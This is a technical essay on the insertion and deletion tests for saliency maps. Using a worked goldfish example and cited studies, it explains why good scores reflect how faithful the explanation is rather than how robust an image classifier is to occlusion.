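# Image classifiers that depend on tiny regions: why good insertion and deletion scores do not show robustness

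## What insertion and deletion scores measure, and what robustness means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "goldfish" or "street sign". Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly, but the label changes when someone covers a small patch with a grey square. This helps a researcher explain the original prediction, because the patch evidently mattered and an explanation that points to it is on the right track. But it is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the classifier, since a sticker or a smear on the lens could cover the same patch.

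Explainable AI, the field that tries to account for the outputs of trained models, has two standard tests that systematically cover and uncover parts of an image. The deletion test removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, and the insertion test adds them to an empty or blurred image. Good results are mostly evidence that the explanation is good rather than the classifier, and a fragile classifier can have very good results.

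Most classifiers compute a probability for every class, and the probabilities add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. A saliency map gives every pixel or patch of one image a score, which is meant to show how much it mattered to the classifier's output. People usually display the scores as a heat map over the image.

Three common methods of making such maps are Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from a network's last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score, and adds them into one coarse map (Fel, 2024, *Sparks of Explainability*). LIME hides random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, using each patch's coefficient as its score. RISE also hides random parts of the image, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) summarizes a pixel's RISE score as the average prediction over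 the masked images that leave that pixel visible. The three methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, and there is rarely a known correct map to compare them with, so researchers use tests such as insertion and deletion to evaluate them.

### The two procedures

The deletion test starts from the intact image.

1. Rank the pixels by saliency, highest first.
2. Replace the top batch of pixels with a baseline, meaning a neutral filler such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image.
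3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the original class, even if another class has overtaken it.
4. Replace the next batch and repeat, usually until none of the original image remains. Then average the recorded probabilities.

A low average in the deletion test counts as good because it means that removing the top-ranked pixels lowered the class probability. The insertion test starts from the baseline alone and restores the original pixels in the same order, and a good result is a high average.

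Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, give the cleanest formulas. In slightly simplified notation, let $f_y$ be the classifier's probability for class $y$. Let $x^{+s}$ be the image that shows only the $s$ highest-ranked pixels of $x$, with the baseline everywhere else, and let $x^{-s}$ be the image with the baseline in those $s$ pixels and the original everywhere else. Then

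$$\mathrm{Ins}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_y(x^{+s}),\qquad \mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_y(x^{-s}),$$

where $S$ is the number of pixels in the image, or in whatever part of it the experimenter chooses to test. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The baseline and the step size also affect the numbers, and practice varies: *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), for example, replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred version.

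The formulas use only the order of the saliency values, not the values themselves. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) illustrated this with four versions of a single map, rescaled so that the high-saliency area looked broader or narrower. The versions looked quite different but had identical scores.

The other consequence is that early pixels affect the score more than late ones. In the insertion test, a pixel restored at the first step appears in all $S$ images, while the last pixel restored appears in one. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) treats this as a defect of insertion in particular, because the first few pixels then determine much of the score on images that are nearly all baseline and look nothing like the original. Its experiments therefore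 rely mainly on deletion.

### Where the tests come from

The deletion test grew out of a procedure that Bach and colleagues had used on binary images, where they flipped single pixels from one state to the other. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour images and to whole regions. They wanted an objective way to compare heat maps, and as far as they knew nobody had raised the question before. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, most relevant first. Their measure was the average fall in the class score,

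$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right],$$

averaged again over all the images, where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". It is the deletion score turned upside down, so a high value is good.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three data sets, replacing the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored better than two other methods on all three data sets. The test evaluated the maps rather than the classifiers, which Samek and colleagues took from other researchers and deliberately left unchanged.

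*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the tests their present form. It added the insertion test and scored both tests by the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels changed. With equal steps, this area is nearly the same as the averages above. On ImageNet photographs and the ResNet50 network, the paper's own method had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. The network and the procedure were the same each time, so the differences come from the maps.

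Both groups also used the scores, at least tentatively, to grade the network. Petsiuk and colleagues remarked that the scores were better for ResNet50 than for an older network, VGG16, which they found intuitive because ResNet50 is the better classifier. Their insertion scores fit this claim, but for all four methods they tried, deletion scores were lower, and so better, on VGG16.

Samek and colleagues tracked one network during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found that AOPC correlated with accuracy. They called this first evidence that heat maps might help to assess a network, and left the question to later research. Their evidence concerns only accuracy on one small data set. Neither group measured its networks' robustness to covered patches or adversarial changes.

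### Necessary and sufficient regions

Between those two papers, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, approached the problem from another side. Instead of grading a finished map, they searched for the region directly. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. With a mask $m$ that is 1 where the image stays and 0 where it goes, and $\Phi(x;m)$ for the image after masking, the search minimises

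$$\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(\Phi(x;m)).$$

The first term is the amount of image deleted, the second is the score for class $c$ after deletion, and $\lambda$ sets how much deleted area a given drop in the score justifies. The goal of the "preservation game" is instead to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest of the image is deleted. Fong and Vedaldi solved both by gradient descent, which is a local search, so the regions it finds may not be the smallest.

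The deletion and insertion games correspond to two kinds of region. A necessary region is a set of pixels whose removal, with the rest of the image intact, changes the predicted class. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) uses the smallest such set as a separate measure called Min-Subset. A sufficient region is a set of pixels that still yields the original class when shown alone. Insertion and deletion scores are not tied to a single region. As *REVEX* (2024) notes, they summarise the whole curve, so nobody has to choose a threshold for when a score has dropped enough.

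A region can be sufficient for a label without being necessary. If a photograph shows two identical street signs, either may be enough for the label, so the evidence is redundant and covering one sign may not change the label. A region can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when a classifier needs two parts together. Sufficient and necessary regions can also differ in size. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deletion game generally picks out fewer pixels than the preservation game, because destroying the evidence for a class takes less than maintaining it.

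Covering the patch with the grey square at the start showed that the patch was necessary for the label. Removing the square did not show that the patch was sufficient, because this restored the entire photograph and the label was bound to return. Testing sufficiency requires showing the classifier the patch with everything else replaced, which is roughly what the early steps of the insertion test do.

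### Why two tests of faithfulness can disagree

Yoshikawa and Iwata state the assumption behind insertion and deletion scores, which is that an explanation is faithful if both scores are excellent. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what a given model does on a given input. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe it as a relation between an explanation and a model, and argue that this relation is only partly specified. "These pixels matter" could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and each reading leads to a different test.

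Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are tests from work on text classifiers, where an explanation is a selected set of words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in class probability after deleting the selected words, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other words, and a small drop is good. Both tests can be applied to images by replacing pixels with a baseline instead of deleting words. Subtracting the deletion score from the probability on the intact image gives the average comprehensiveness of the top-ranked sets of pixels, and subtracting the insertion score gives their average sufficiency.

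Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four input features, and each explanation selects two of them. Rescaled to probabilities, with 1.00 for the complete input, the numbers are:

| Features selected | Probability with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
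|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 support the class better on their own. Features 3 and 4 are harder to do without. Nothing odd is going on inside the model, whose score never falls when a feature is added. So the conflict is not a measurement error that a more careful experiment would remove, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test needs a justification from the use of the explanation. (They leave open whether the choice of baseline is part of what one decides to measure or part of how one measures it.)

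Something similar happens in practice. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares nine methods on photographs of birds, with scores as percentages of the confidence on the full image. B-cos ViT has the second-best deletion score, 14.7, and the worst insertion score, 36.9. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because several of the nine methods are classifiers with built-in explanations, so the methods differ in more than their maps.

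### Faithful maps, right evidence and robust predictions

A saliency map can be faithful to a classifier that uses the wrong evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a picture "car" because of the road. A map that highlights the road is then correct, but it would score badly if compared with a box that a human drew around the car. For this reason they kept human judgement out of the tests, which makes sense if the aim is to find out what the network does. The scores therefore contain no information about what the network should use.

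In an image that Fong and Vedaldi's network classified as "chocolate sauce", their search picked out a spoon rather than the expected jar of sauce. They covered each by hand, and covering the spoon lowered the score more. They guessed that the training pictures for this class contained more spoons than jars, and looking through some of them seemed to confirm it. The explanation passes the deletion test, but only a person who knows the task can decide whether a spoon is acceptable evidence of chocolate sauce.

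Robustness is a separate property that concerns only the prediction. Occlusion robustness is how well a classifier keeps its correct prediction when part of the image is covered. To measure it, we fix the size, position and filling of the covers in advance, then count how many correct predictions stay correct. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps its correct prediction under small changes chosen to fool it. In the usual formulation, the label must stay correct for every change $\delta$ up to some size $\varepsilon$. Such a change may spread over the whole image and be invisible to a person.

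A model may classify images correctly when patches are covered and still fail when a faint pattern of noise is added. Samek and colleagues pointed out that an adversarial change has to shift the pixel values in a very particular direction, whereas they were looking for regions where almost any replacement would destroy the prediction.

Measured robustness also depends on how failures are counted. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that process images and text together, uses two measures for changes such as shifts, rotations and empty boxes placed over the image. The flip rate is the share of all trials in which the answer changes. Image vulnerability is the share of images for which at least one trial changes the answer. If each of 100 images gets ten boxes, and exactly one box per image flips the answer, the flip rate is 10% and the vulnerability is 100%.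 Both measures count changes even when the model's original answer was wrong, so an assessment of robustness as defined here would first exclude those images.

These calculations don't use a saliency map. Shanklin and colleagues count a test as a test of faithfulness only if it uses the explanation, either to choose the altered images or to judge the response. By that standard, a flip rate measures something other than faithfulness, and a deletion score is no substitute for a flip rate.

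The deletion test does touch on robustness in one respect. Petsiuk and colleagues describe its aim as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". If deleting the very few pixels that a map ranks highest is enough to do this, the map gets a good score, and people who rely on the classifier learn where a sticker could fool it.

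## Why dependence on a small patch produces good scores

An artificial example, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how one small patch can make a classifier fragile and its scores excellent. Divide a photograph into a grid of 14 by 14, which makes 196 patches, and let a goldfish fill 40 of them. Three classifiers give the label "goldfish" a probability of 0.95. When someone covers patches, this probability either stays at 0.95 or drops to 0.05, with nothing in between, and at 0.05 another label takes over. The classifiers differ only in the evidence they need:

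- Classifier A needs all 4 patches of one small block, say the one around the eye.
- Classifier B needs any 4 of the goldfish's 40 patches.
- Classifier C needs all 40.

Each classifier has a faithful saliency map, which here means one that ranks every patch the classifier uses above every patch it ignores. A's map ranks the four patches of the block highest, and the maps for B and C rank the 40 goldfish patches highest. No other ranking would score better on either test, so any difference between the scores must come from the classifiers.

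(Real networks are less tidy. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that the ranking with the best insertion score also picks out the best set of pixels at every size, but only if the best set of $n$ pixels always lies inside the best set of $n+1$.)

Suppose that the $k$-th removal flips the class. The deletion test averages the class probability over 196 altered images. The probability is 0.95 in the first $k-1$ of them and 0.05 in the rest, so

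$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{0.95(k-1)+0.05(196-(k-1))}{196}=0.05+\frac{0.9(k-1)}{196}.$$

In the insertion test, suppose that the class comes back when $m$ patches are in place. Now the first $m-1$ images have the low probability and the rest have the high one, which gives

$$\mathrm{Ins}=0.95-\frac{0.9(m-1)}{196}.$$

A needs all four patches of its block, so $k=1$ and $m=4$. B needs any four of the 40 goldfish patches, so it keeps its class until only three remain, which gives $k=37$ and $m=4$. C needs all 40, so $k=1$ and $m=40$. The last column below comes from a separate test in which 20 of the 196 patches are covered at random.

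| Classifier | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Chance of keeping its class with 20 random patches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.936 | 65% |
| B | 0.215 | 0.936 | 100% |
| C | 0.050 | 0.771 | 0.8% |

A has the best pair of scores, since it ties with C on deletion and with B on insertion. Yet covering just one patch can change A's label, while B's label stays the same no matter which 36 patches are covered.

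A does fairly well under the random covers because its block is small and easy to miss. A keeps its class if all 20 covers miss the block, and the chance of that is $\frac{176}{196}\cdot\frac{175}{195}\cdot\frac{174}{194}\cdot\frac{173}{193}\approx 0.65$. C keeps its class only if the covers miss all 40 of its patches, which almost never happens. B can lose at most 20 of its 40 patches. If someone chooses where to put the cover, A is as weak as C.

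### What each score records

With a faithful map, $k$ is the size of the smallest necessary region. The deletion formula can be solved for it:

$$k=1+\frac{196\,(\mathrm{Del}-0.05)}{0.9}.$$

If classifiers have equally faithful maps and the same class probabilities before and after the necessary region is covered, their deletion scores depend only on the size of the smallest necessary region. A low score means that covering a small region changes the label, so the classifier is vulnerable to occlusion.

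Redundant evidence makes B robust but worsens its deletion score. B can recognise the goldfish from 91,390 different sets of four patches, and a cover has to hide part of every set before the label changes. B's deletion curve therefore falls slowly, which gives B the worst deletion score of the three.

The insertion score depends on the size of the smallest sufficient region, but not on how many such regions there are. A has one and B has 91,390, yet both score 0.936.

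Combining the scores doesn't help much. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025), a study of models that outline objects after seeing a few examples, warns that neither score alone is directly comparable across models, and uses insertion minus deletion instead. This difference is 0.886 for A, 0.721 for B and 0.721 for C. The tie between B and C is not a coincidence. For a classifier that needs any $q$ out of $n$ patches, $k=n-q+1$ and $m=q$, so

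$$\mathrm{Ins}-\mathrm{Del}=0.9\left(1-\frac{n-1}{196}\right),$$

and $q$ has dropped out. The difference depends on how many patches the classifier uses, not on how many of them it can afford to lose. It may well be a sensible measure of how concentrated the evidence is, but it can't separate the most robust of the three classifiers from the one that fails most often.

### Reading the score as a share of the image

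In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) interpret the deletion score similarly for a real network. They take a photograph that the network confidently labels as an albatross and rank its pixels by integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient of the output along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Then they replace the pixels with black in that order. The deletion score is 0.27, which they take to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be replaced before the network no longer recognizes the albatross at all.

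This reading is exact if the probability drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. In the goldfish example the probability never drops below 0.05, which inflates the estimate a little. B's score of 0.215 would give 42 patches instead of 37, and A's 0.050 would give ten instead of one. The shape of the curve matters more. If the probability falls from 1 to 0 in a straight line, the area under the curve is half the share of pixels removed when it reaches 0. A score of 0.27 would mean that the probability has halved after 27% of the pixels are removed and reaches zero after 54%. I would therefore treat 27% only as a rough estimate of where the probability falls.

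Hama and colleagues also work out how joint effects change the area under the curve. They split the model's output into the effects of each input alone and interactions, the extra changes that appear when several inputs change together. An interaction affects the curve only after all its inputs have changed.

A and C are the purest cases. Restoring three of A's four patches does nothing, and restoring the fourth adds 0.9. This interaction is present in $196-m+1$ of the 196 images, so the insertion score is $0.05+0.9(196-m+1)/196$, which is equivalent to the formula above. In the deletion test, deleting the first of these patches removes the whole effect. C requires all 40 of its patches, so it has a poor insertion score and a perfect deletion score.

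The insertion test suggests that C depends on 40 patches and the deletion test suggests that it depends on one. These results are compatible because the first test measures how much has to be visible and the second measures how little has to be hidden. Hama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict. An insertion test that starts from a blurred image may show that a classification depends on many pixels. A deletion test will show that few pixels need to change if its replacement pixels come from an adversarial image chosen to differ from the original in only a few places. They conclude that "both are correct because they address different issues".

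### Whether the classifier is fooled

Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim as fooling the classifier, which suggests that the classifier makes a mistake. Whether it does depends on how much of the object remains in the image.

When A changes its label, 39 of the goldfish's 40 patches are still in plain view. Anyone looking at the picture would go on calling it a goldfish, so A has been fooled in the ordinary sense, and so has C. B changes its label when three patches of goldfish remain. A person might not recognise the fish from those either, and giving up the label at that point is arguably the right response. The deletion test treats the two events alike, except that it rewards the map more when the label changes early. So the better the deletion score, the better the word "fooled" tends to fit. (In one photograph from the RISE paper, Hama and colleagues point out, covering about 4%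 of the pixels overturns the label.)

The choice of baseline in the RISE paper shows the same tension. Petsiuk and colleagues used blurring for insertion, but for deletion they replaced the removed pixels with a constant value because they found that blurring small regions did not help. They explained that a good classifier can usually fill in the missing details from the surroundings and from what little survives the blur. The constant value is reasonable for testing maps, because a test can't distinguish one map from another if the classifier's output barely changes. But we would want a classifier to fill in missing details when its camera has a dirty lens, and the constant value was chosen to prevent that.

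### A grade for the map

The deletion score of 0.050 is an accurate rating of A's map, which ranks the four decisive patches first. If the map ranked them last, the scores for the same classifier would be 0.932 for deletion and 0.055 for insertion. It is therefore a mistake to read the 0.050 as a rating of A itself.

Shanklin and colleagues build this restriction into their definitions. They compare explanations of the same output of the same model. They also treat two versions of a test as equivalent if multiplying one version's scores by a positive number and then adding another number gives the other version's scores. Both numbers may vary with the model and the image. Adding 0.2 to every deletion score for B, but not to A's, would therefore produce an equivalent test. The ranking of B's maps would stay the same, but the comparison between A and B would change.

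B and C show the problem most directly, because the same map is faithful to both. The rankings are identical, but B scores 0.215 and 0.936 while C scores 0.050 and 0.771, so the map can't account for any of the difference.

We can go further and throw the map away. Suppose that the ranking is random, and average the scores over all possible rankings. If a classifier uses $n$ patches, the $j$-th of them to come up has an average position of $197j/(n+1)$, and putting these positions into the two formulas gives the right-hand columns:

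| Classifier | Deletion, faithful map | Insertion, faithful map | Deletion, random ranking | Insertion, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.936 | 0.226 | 0.231 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.936 | 0.862 | 0.866 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.771 | 0.067 | 0.072 |

Within each row, the faithful map gets the better scores, but a comparison between rows can favor the worse map. A random ranking on C gets a deletion score of 0.067, which is far better than the 0.215 of a perfect ranking on B. With a random ranking, the deletion test measures how well the class holds up on average as patches are covered at random, not the quality of a map. A high value is then desirable, and B has one. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* reports that the scores of its random baseline also differ between real models.

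Researchers still compare these scores across different models. Petsiuk and colleagues did so with ResNet50 and VGG16. More recently, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, with two families of convolutional networks, using 594 samples for each. ViT-Tiny's deletion score was less than half that of either convolutional family. Its curve dropped steeply within the first 20% of pixels and was close to chance by 40%. The paper calls this the most faithful result and concludes that the map concentrates on a small set of relevant pixels.

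That may be true, and ViT-Tiny's better insertion score is consistent with it. But the comparison changes both the network and the map, and a network that depends on a small region, with no backup elsewhere in the image, would produce the same curves. The difference would matter in a factory, where dust can settle on a small region.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) interprets a higher deletion score as a difference between networks in one case and as a flaw in the explanation in another. A surrogate network's deletion score was 11.8% higher than the original's, and the paper suggests that the original may rely on fewer pixels while the surrogate uses them more evenly. Another variant had a deletion score 44.2% higher and an insertion score 7% lower, and the paper concludes that the variant is considerably less faithful. Either interpretation could be correct, but the deletion score alone isn't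 enough to tell which.

A related score for maps shows the confusion more clearly. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, make small adversarial changes to pixels instead of removing them. For a set $S$ of top-ranked pixels, they look for the smallest change $\delta$ that is zero outside $S$ and alters the label. A small $\delta$ counts in favour of the map, because it suggests that the pixels in $S$ matter. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, describe the score as measuring how easy it is to attack the network by changing only the pixels that the explanation marks as important. But some networks are easier to attack than others whatever the map, so a small $\delta$ may be due to an easily attacked network rather than a good map.

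### Why a steep fall is better evidence than a slow one

In the goldfish example we know the maps are faithful. With a real network nobody knows this in advance, and the uncertainty affects how we interpret steep falls differently from how it affects our interpretation of slow ones.

A steep fall in the deletion curve shows that covering a few patches made the class probability collapse, however the map was made. For a curve of any shape, the deletion score gives an upper limit on how much had to be covered to bring the probability below 0.5. If the score is $d$, the probability cannot have been 0.5 or higher for more than a share $2d$ of the steps, since those steps alone would push the average above $d$. RISE's average score of 0.108 on ResNet50 therefore implies that covering at most about 22% of the pixels with the constant filler was enough, on average, to bring the class probability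 below one half.

The score may fall slowly because the classifier has redundant evidence, like B, or because the map missed the decisive patch. Suppose A's map wrongly ranks 36 background patches above the block. The label now flips at the 37th removal and the deletion score is 0.215, the same as B's, although covering the block alone would still change A's label. The insertion score helps a little, because A now gets 0.771 and B gets 0.936. But C also gets 0.771 with a perfect map, so the two scores together still don't identify the cause.

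Ruling out a small decisive region means covering combinations of patches that were not chosen from the map. There are about 60 million ways to cover just four of the 196 patches.

Research on adversarial attacks has the same asymmetry, as Hsieh and colleagues explain. Finding the smallest change that alters a network's label is intractable in general. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the smallest change can be no larger than the one that worked. A lower bound requires verification, a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the label. The deletion test, like an attack, gives an upper bound. If the $k$-th removal flips the class, the smallest necessary region has at most $k$ patches, and possibly far fewer.

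Maps can miss regions a network depends on, and deletion scores vary widely as a result. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, tested a dozen mapping methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On VGG16, the average deletion score ranged from 0.099 with their own method to 0.258 with LIME. The network was the same throughout, so someone who saw only the LIME curve would have thought it much harder to disturb than it was. Even the best of the usual methods may leave room for improvement. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used beam search, which extends several promising partial rankings at once and keeps the best, to look for rankings that score well. The resulting rankings beat the standard explanation methods on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

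Redundancy makes a map more likely to miss important regions when the method covers one region at a time and records the drop. Novello and colleagues point out that covering a single eye or a mouth may hardly affect the prediction for a face, while covering both together may change it substantially. Covering any one patch doesn't change B's output at all, so a map made this way is blank and its ranking is arbitrary. From the table above, B's deletion score would then average 0.862, and its prediction would flip at around the 178th removal. B is robust, but covering 37 well-chosen patches is enough to flip its prediction, so such a slow curve would exaggerate its robustness nearly fivefold.

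### Where the example is idealised

Real classifiers seldom switch between two probabilities. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) studied how 13 networks combine patches. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets that kept at least 90% of the original class probability when the rest of the image was blurred. The sets averaged between 5.5 and 8.8 patches, depending on the network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also finds that the size of such regions varies between models. Jiang, Khorram and Li's search found roughly 7 to 13 sets per image, so most of these networks have some of B's redundancy, though far fewer than 91,390 alternatives.

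Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from the minimal sets one at a time. In some networks the probability dropped quickly, as it does for A and C. In others it declined gradually, which they call compositional behaviour. They found that about 7,270 of the reduced sets per image kept at least half of the original probability for Swin-T, a transformer, compared with about 300 for ResNet50. They note that a network can withstand covers either by having alternative sets or by losing confidence slowly as patches disappear.

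With gradual curves, the score no longer determines the size of the necessary region, because the label can change while the probability of the original class is still well above zero. For example, removing the first patch might lower a classifier's probability for "goldfish" to 0.215, where it stays until the end, and raise its probability for "carp" to 0.7. This classifier has the same deletion score as B, 0.215, but its label changes after one patch is removed.

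Insertion and deletion scores also depend on a classifier's starting confidence. All three classifiers start at 0.95, which isolates the effect of the regions, but real networks start at different confidences. If B started at 0.56 and still dropped to 0.05, its deletion score would improve from 0.215 to 0.144 and its insertion score would worsen from 0.936 to 0.552, although it could withstand the same covers.

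Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, found this pattern when they compared five ordinary convolutional networks with versions of the same networks trained on adversarial images. This training lowered ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.89 to 0.56. The adversarially trained versions had better deletion scores and worse insertion scores. Across the networks, the rank correlation between mean confidence and mean deletion score was 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare models whose confidence differs.

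A low deletion score does not always indicate a fragile network, since the networks that were harder to attack had the lower scores here. The scores indicate fragility only when the networks are equally confident and their maps are equally faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) normalises the areas to allow for differences in calibration, which should help when confidence differs. Normalising would not change the order of A, B and C, because their confidence is already equal.

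The example also assumes that covering a patch only removes information. In practice, the cover itself can disturb the network, an effect called missingness bias. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that a ResNet50V2 network assigns a class with high probability to some baseline images on their own. A steep fall would still prove that this particular filler, in those places, lowers the class probability, but not that the network relied on the covered pixels.

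## Running the tests and comparing scores between models

Running an insertion or deletion test means choosing what replaces the removed pixels, how many to remove at a time, whether to remove single pixels or whole patches, how much of the curve to average, and which network output to record. Researchers have not settled on a standard for any of these choices, and each can change the scores of a classifier that depends on a small region. Comparing classifiers is harder still, because they also differ in how confident they are.

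### The baseline

*Back to the Baseline* ranks more than 15 mapping methods by their deletion scores on one ResNet50 network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and then repeats the ranking with other baselines. These baselines add random noise, insert a single value such as zero or the mean, shuffle or average nearby pixels, or keep part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking changes so much between baselines that a researcher could choose one to favour a particular method.

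The paper proves that this can happen even with a linear model, whose output is $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best ranking depends on both the pixel's weight and its value. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by the noise times $w_i$, so the best ranking depends on the weight alone. Each ranking is correct for its own kind of change, and no single map can be best for both.

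A good baseline would remove the information in the covered pixels and still leave an image that resembles a real one. *Back to the Baseline* measures removal by the drop in the logits, the network's raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. It measures resemblance by the distance between the altered image and the nearest real image, calculated from the network's internal features. None of the usual baselines does well on both measures. Those that remove information efficiently also move the image away from real images fastest.

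The paper proposes generating a baseline image for which all the features in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This improves the trade-off, but each network then has its own baseline, which makes it awkward to compare two networks under the same conditions.

The choice of baseline, the values that replace deleted pixels, can double the apparent size of the region a classifier needs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* gives deletion scores for the same network and maps with two baselines, zeros and blurring. The score is 0.09 with zeros and 0.20 with blurring on photographs of cars, 0.13 and 0.27 on dogs, and 0.08 and 0.17 on aircraft. The blurred pixels may still show enough colour and shape for the network to use, or the zeros may do damage beyond removing information, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

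Insertion rankings are steadier. *Back to the Baseline* finds that they change little across 11 baselines, but doesn't treat this as a strength. About 80% of the insertion score comes from images that are far from any real image, while 80% of the deletion score comes from images that are still fairly close. The insertion test starts from an image that is all filler, so the maps that score best are those that quickly make the image more familiar to the network, whatever the filler is. If a classifier returns to its original class when 4 of 196 patches are in place, the other 98% of the image is still filler, so the evidence that four patches are enough comes from an image unlike anything in the training data.

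### When the hole itself changes the prediction

*Back to the Baseline* credits the term "missingness bias" to Jain and colleagues (2022). The bias arises because a network has no way to represent a pixel as missing. It processes a grey square as a flat area with four straight edges, and these may count as evidence for some class.

Suppose a network has only two classes and gives a photograph a logit of 5 for "goldfish" and 3 for "street sign". The probability of "goldfish" is $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$. A patch of empty water is then covered with grey. The grey patch looks a little like part of a sign, so it adds 3 to the logit for "street sign" and leaves the logit for "goldfish" at 5. The probability of "goldfish" falls to 0.27 and the label changes, although every pixel of the fish is still visible. A deletion test would count the patch of water as important evidence for the fish.

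Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) give some idea of the size of the effect in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*. They covered single patches of 14 by 14 pixels in 244 ImageNet photographs and recorded the change in ResNet-50's logit. With constant grey, 22.4% of the background patches changed the logit more than the median patch on the object did. The figure was 18.5% with blurring and 16.2% with a filler that keeps the average colour of each block. Some background patches contain real evidence, like the road under a car, but the photographs were the same each time, so the difference between 22.4% and 16.2% is due to the filler.

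A filler can also have a meaning. Nourelahi and colleagues note that black pixels stand for darkness in a picture of a matchstick. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses images that mark each chip on a silicon wafer as good or defective, and its filler is the value for the area outside the wafer. Wafers without a defect pattern have some of the highest deletion scores in the study, between 0.59 and 0.87 depending on the network. This is probably because blanking out chips does not create a defect, so the label "None" remains a reasonable answer for most of the test.

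Some classifiers can leave out a removed region, so it doesn't need to be filled. A vision transformer receives an image as a list of patches, and patches can be left off the list, which is why *Back to the Baseline* considers the problem slightly better posed for transformers. The pathology classifier that Danese and colleagues tested divides a microscope slide into tiles and discards those without tissue. When they mask a whole tile, the classifier usually discards it too and uses only the remaining tiles. An ordinary convolutional network can't skip part of an image, so the removed pixels need a filler.

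For such networks, two controls help to separate the loss of evidence from the effect of the hole:

- Repeat the test with several baselines, such as grey, noise and a heavy blur. If covering a region changes the label with all of them, an accidental resemblance between the filler and another class is an unlikely explanation. If only grey changes the label, the grey is suspect.
- Cover equally large regions in random places, with the same shape and filler. If covering the top-ranked block changes the label in 60 of 100 images and covering a random block changes it in 5, the hole explains very little. If random blocks change it in 50, the ranking has found hardly anything special. Random blocks sometimes hit real evidence, so this control tends to overstate the effect of the hole.

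An odd result in Danese and colleagues' study suggests that the shape of the random regions matters. They tested 13 mapping methods on VGG16, including their own, with a random map as a control. The random map's deletion score was 0.090, better than 11 of the 13 methods. RISE scored 0.115 and LIME 0.111. The random map probably did well because deleting scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole image, whereas deleting a compact blob leaves everything around it intact. On insertion, the random map did worse than RISE, as expected, scoring 0.239 against 0.675. Someone who compared a compact region with scattered random pixels could wrongly conclude that the region was unimportant.

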